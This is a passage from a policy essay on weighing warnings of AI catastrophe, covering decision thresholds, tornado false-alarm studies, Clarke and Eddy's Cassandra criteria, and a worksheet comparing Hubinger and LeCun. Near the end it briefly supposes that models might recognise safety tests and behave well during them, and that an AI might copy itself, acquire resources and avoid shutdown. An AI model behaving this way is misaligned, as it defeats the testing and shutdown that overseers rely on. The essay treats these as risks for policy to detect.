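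Counting the harms of acting is a better defence when the stakes are extinction, because acting might cause extinction too. Commenters on the voting post note that many people in AI safety think some respected projects make catastrophe more likely, though they disagree about which. Suppose a halt to AI development would avert half the risk of extinction (e) but add one percentage point (r) by leaving the field to less careful developers. The money hardly matters beside losses this large, so the halt is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction without it (p) exceeds roughly r ÷ e, or 2%. A speaker can't lower that threshold by placing a higher value on humanity's survival, because doing so raises the halt's expected benefit and harm in the same proportion. Opponents of a measure could abuse this method by inventing harms, so they should have to give evidence for r, just as supporters should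 for p.

A committee can also decide, before hearing any speaker, that it will respond to a claim without evidence with at most a hearing and a request for documents, however terrible the claimed danger. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with similar advice: a friend urges Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations when he plans for future muggings. This limit will sometimes leave a true warning without an adequate response, because some true warnings cannot be backed by evidence anyone can show. The harm is smaller if the committee's first response is to look for evidence.

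Price thinks even a very small risk of AI catastrophe deserves attention. He suggests the serious accident rate in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. Nobody could show that the risk is that small, so his standard is a good reason to investigate AI, but legislators can't use it to choose which measure to adopt.

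### Whether false alarms use up trust

Anyone who acts at a threshold of 0.2% should expect up to 499 out of 500 such alarms to be false. If false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, each one does harm that the formula leaves out. The best evidence on this comes from American tornado warnings, because about three in four are false alarms.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events. Only 11% of households responded. People in counties where a higher share of warnings were false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But that share did not predict people's estimates of how common false alarms were, so it is unclear how it could have changed their behaviour.

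A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were actually more likely to take shelter.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that a rise of one standard deviation in an area's false-alarm ratio increased expected deaths by 12% to 29%, other things being equal. Deaths are the outcome that matters most, but they did not observe how people responded to the warnings.

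In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), 354 people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included*, participants followed the advice less often when 38 of the computer's 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms than when it gave 29 false alarms. The effect was moderate.

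The "cry wolf" effect is real in some settings, but weaker and less regular than in the fable. Trainor and colleagues cite earlier studies that found no such effect for hurricanes or floods. Lim and colleagues cite one in which missed tornadoes also reduced trust in the forecasters, so failing to warn can do harm too. Frequent false alarms can still do serious local damage. In Carnation, Washington, a faulty siren has repeatedly signaled that a dam has failed. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor says he drives to the evacuation site each time and finds that "nobody's coming up".

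People might lose trust in AI warnings faster than in tornado warnings. An AI law can burden companies for years, whereas sheltering from a tornado takes minutes. People also learn within the hour whether a tornado came, but a forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next decade can look like a false alarm long before anyone can judge it. People who issue warnings can reduce this loss of trust by stating a probability and a date, and by explaining afterwards why the warning was reasonable. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) similarly advises that transparency can reduce scepticism.

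### Clarke and Eddy's search for ignored warnings

Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official who had warned about al-Qaeda before the September 2001 attacks, worried more about true warnings that people ignore. In *Warnings* (2017), he and R.P. Eddy examine people they call Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Among these people are Ivor van Heerden, who predicted that a hurricane would flood New Orleans, and Harry Markopolos, who told regulators that the financier Bernard Madoff was a fraud.

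From these cases Clarke and Eddy draw up a list of warning signs under four headings, and they rate how strongly each sign is present:

- the warning, for example whether it describes something that has never happened before
- the decision-makers, for example whether each can leave the problem to someone else
- the person giving the warning, for example whether they are a proven expert who argues from data
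- the critics, for example whether they have money or a reputation at stake

They then apply the list to dangers that had not yet arrived. Their candidate for AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Clarke and Eddy's method is flawed because they chose their past cases after they knew who had been right. Suppose 80% of the people who gave ignored but true warnings were data-driven experts. If 60% of the people who gave false warnings were too, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3, and a study of ignored warnings that came true can't provide the second figure. Some of the signs, such as officials' laziness, also explain why people ignore a warning without bearing on whether it is true, since officials can be just as lazy about a false alarm.

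Their list of future dangers is a fairer test because they published it in advance. It included a pandemic, and one began less than three years later. But many experts had been predicting a pandemic, so this success is only weak evidence for the method. The list is most useful to a committee that has already rejected a warning, because it can show whether the members had a reason to think the warning was false or were just busy.

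### Matching responses to credibility

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. Bengio and colleagues explain that the dilemma arises because AI's abilities change quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its effects. It is worst where scientists understand the least. The report describes practices such as testing, incident reporting and building society's resilience, but makes no specific policy recommendations.

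The dilemma is much less severe for cheap measures that governments can reverse, and some of these also produce the missing evidence. The table ranks five responses to a possible $10 trillion catastrophe, using invented costs and effects to show how widely the thresholds vary.

| Response | Cost | Share of loss averted | Threshold | What a government can undo | Credibility needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
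| Require disclosure | $100 million | 1% | 0.1% | The rule, though published secrets stay public | A specific claim from someone placed to know, even without proof |
| Fund tests | $1 billion | 5% | 0.2% | Future spending | A claim that a test could support or undermine |
| Prepare defences | $10 billion | 20% | 0.5% | Little, but defences may help against other dangers | An ability that outside testers have confirmed, or a route to harm that specialists find plausible |
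| Halt development if testers make a stated finding | $1 trillion if triggered | 50% if triggered | 0.8% | The rule, until the finding appears | A causal story with a step that testers could detect in time |
| Halt development now | $1 trillion | 50% | 20% | The halt, but not the lost time or a lead lost to rivals | A confirmed finding of grave danger, and good reason to think the halt would hold |

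The conditional rule is worth adopting at a far lower probability of danger than an immediate halt, because it would rarely impose the full cost. Suppose testers would make the finding that triggers a halt 60% of the time if the danger is real and 2% of the time if it isn't. If the starting probability of danger is 3%, the rule has a 1.8% chance of causing a justified halt and a 1.9% chance of causing a needless one. Its expected cost is about $37 billion and its expected saving is $90 billion. An immediate halt would cost $1 trillion for an expected saving of $150 billion.

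The rule still misses 40% of real dangers, and it would miss more if models recognised the tests and behaved well during them. It also depends on reviewers who are free to report the finding, and on a government that keeps its word when the halt becomes expensive. Most existing arrangements of this kind are weaker. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing risks as their models improve, but such plans remain largely voluntary.

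If the catastrophe were extinction, the thresholds based on money would all fall almost to zero. The decision to halt would then depend on whether a halt would reduce the risk more than it added to it. Legislators can't judge that from a forecast of extinction alone, however credible the forecaster. They would also need evidence about whether other countries would join, how anyone would detect cheating, and who would take the lead if the halt failed.

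### A worksheet for a warning and its rival

The worksheet below has the same questions for Hubinger's warning and Yann LeCun's reassurance. An imaginary official has filled it in, using their own judgement to set the likelihood ratios.

| Question | Hubinger's warning | LeCun's reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| What is the claim, and by what date? | More than a 10% chance of extinction within ten years | No worry about AI wiping out humanity; no figure or date |
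| What can anyone check now? | Whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence | Whether current methods are reaching their limits |
| What does the speaker know best? | Alignment research, not war or politics | How AI systems learn, not war or politics |
| Who agrees on separate evidence? | Unclear, since colleagues share many of his sources | Unclear, since sceptics share some arguments |
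| How good are the speaker's past forecasts? | Not yet audited | Not yet audited |
| What does the speaker expect within a year, and what would change their mind? | Ask him | Ask him |
| What could the speaker gain or lose? | A job at a company about to sell shares, which his admission embarrasses | The success of a company built on a rival approach |
| What could the speaker safely show? | The gaps in Anthropic's alignment plans | Reasons for ruling out each route to catastrophe |
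| What have reviewers confirmed? | AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research | The risk from Anthropic's automated research is low for now |
| How many times likelier is the statement if the danger is real? | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The official then completes the decision:

1. Probability. The official starts with a 2% chance of a $10 trillion AI catastrophe by 2036. The two ratios multiply to 1.2, which raises it to about 2.4%. The speakers have nearly cancelled each other out.
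2. Measures above their threshold. On the invented figures, these are disclosure, tests, defences and the conditional halt. An immediate halt falls far short.
3. Sensitivity. If the true figure were 0.3%, only disclosure and tests would qualify, so the official begins with those. At 10%, an immediate halt would still fail on these figures, but the official notes that a risk of extinction would require a separate comparison of the halt's own dangers.
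4. Provisional decision. Require disclosure and fund tests now, cost the defences, and draft the conditional rule.
5. What would change it. The official would reopen the question of a halt if outside testers confirmed that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Good tests that looked for this ability and didn't find it would lower the estimate.
6. Review date. 1 December 2027, or within a week of any such finding.
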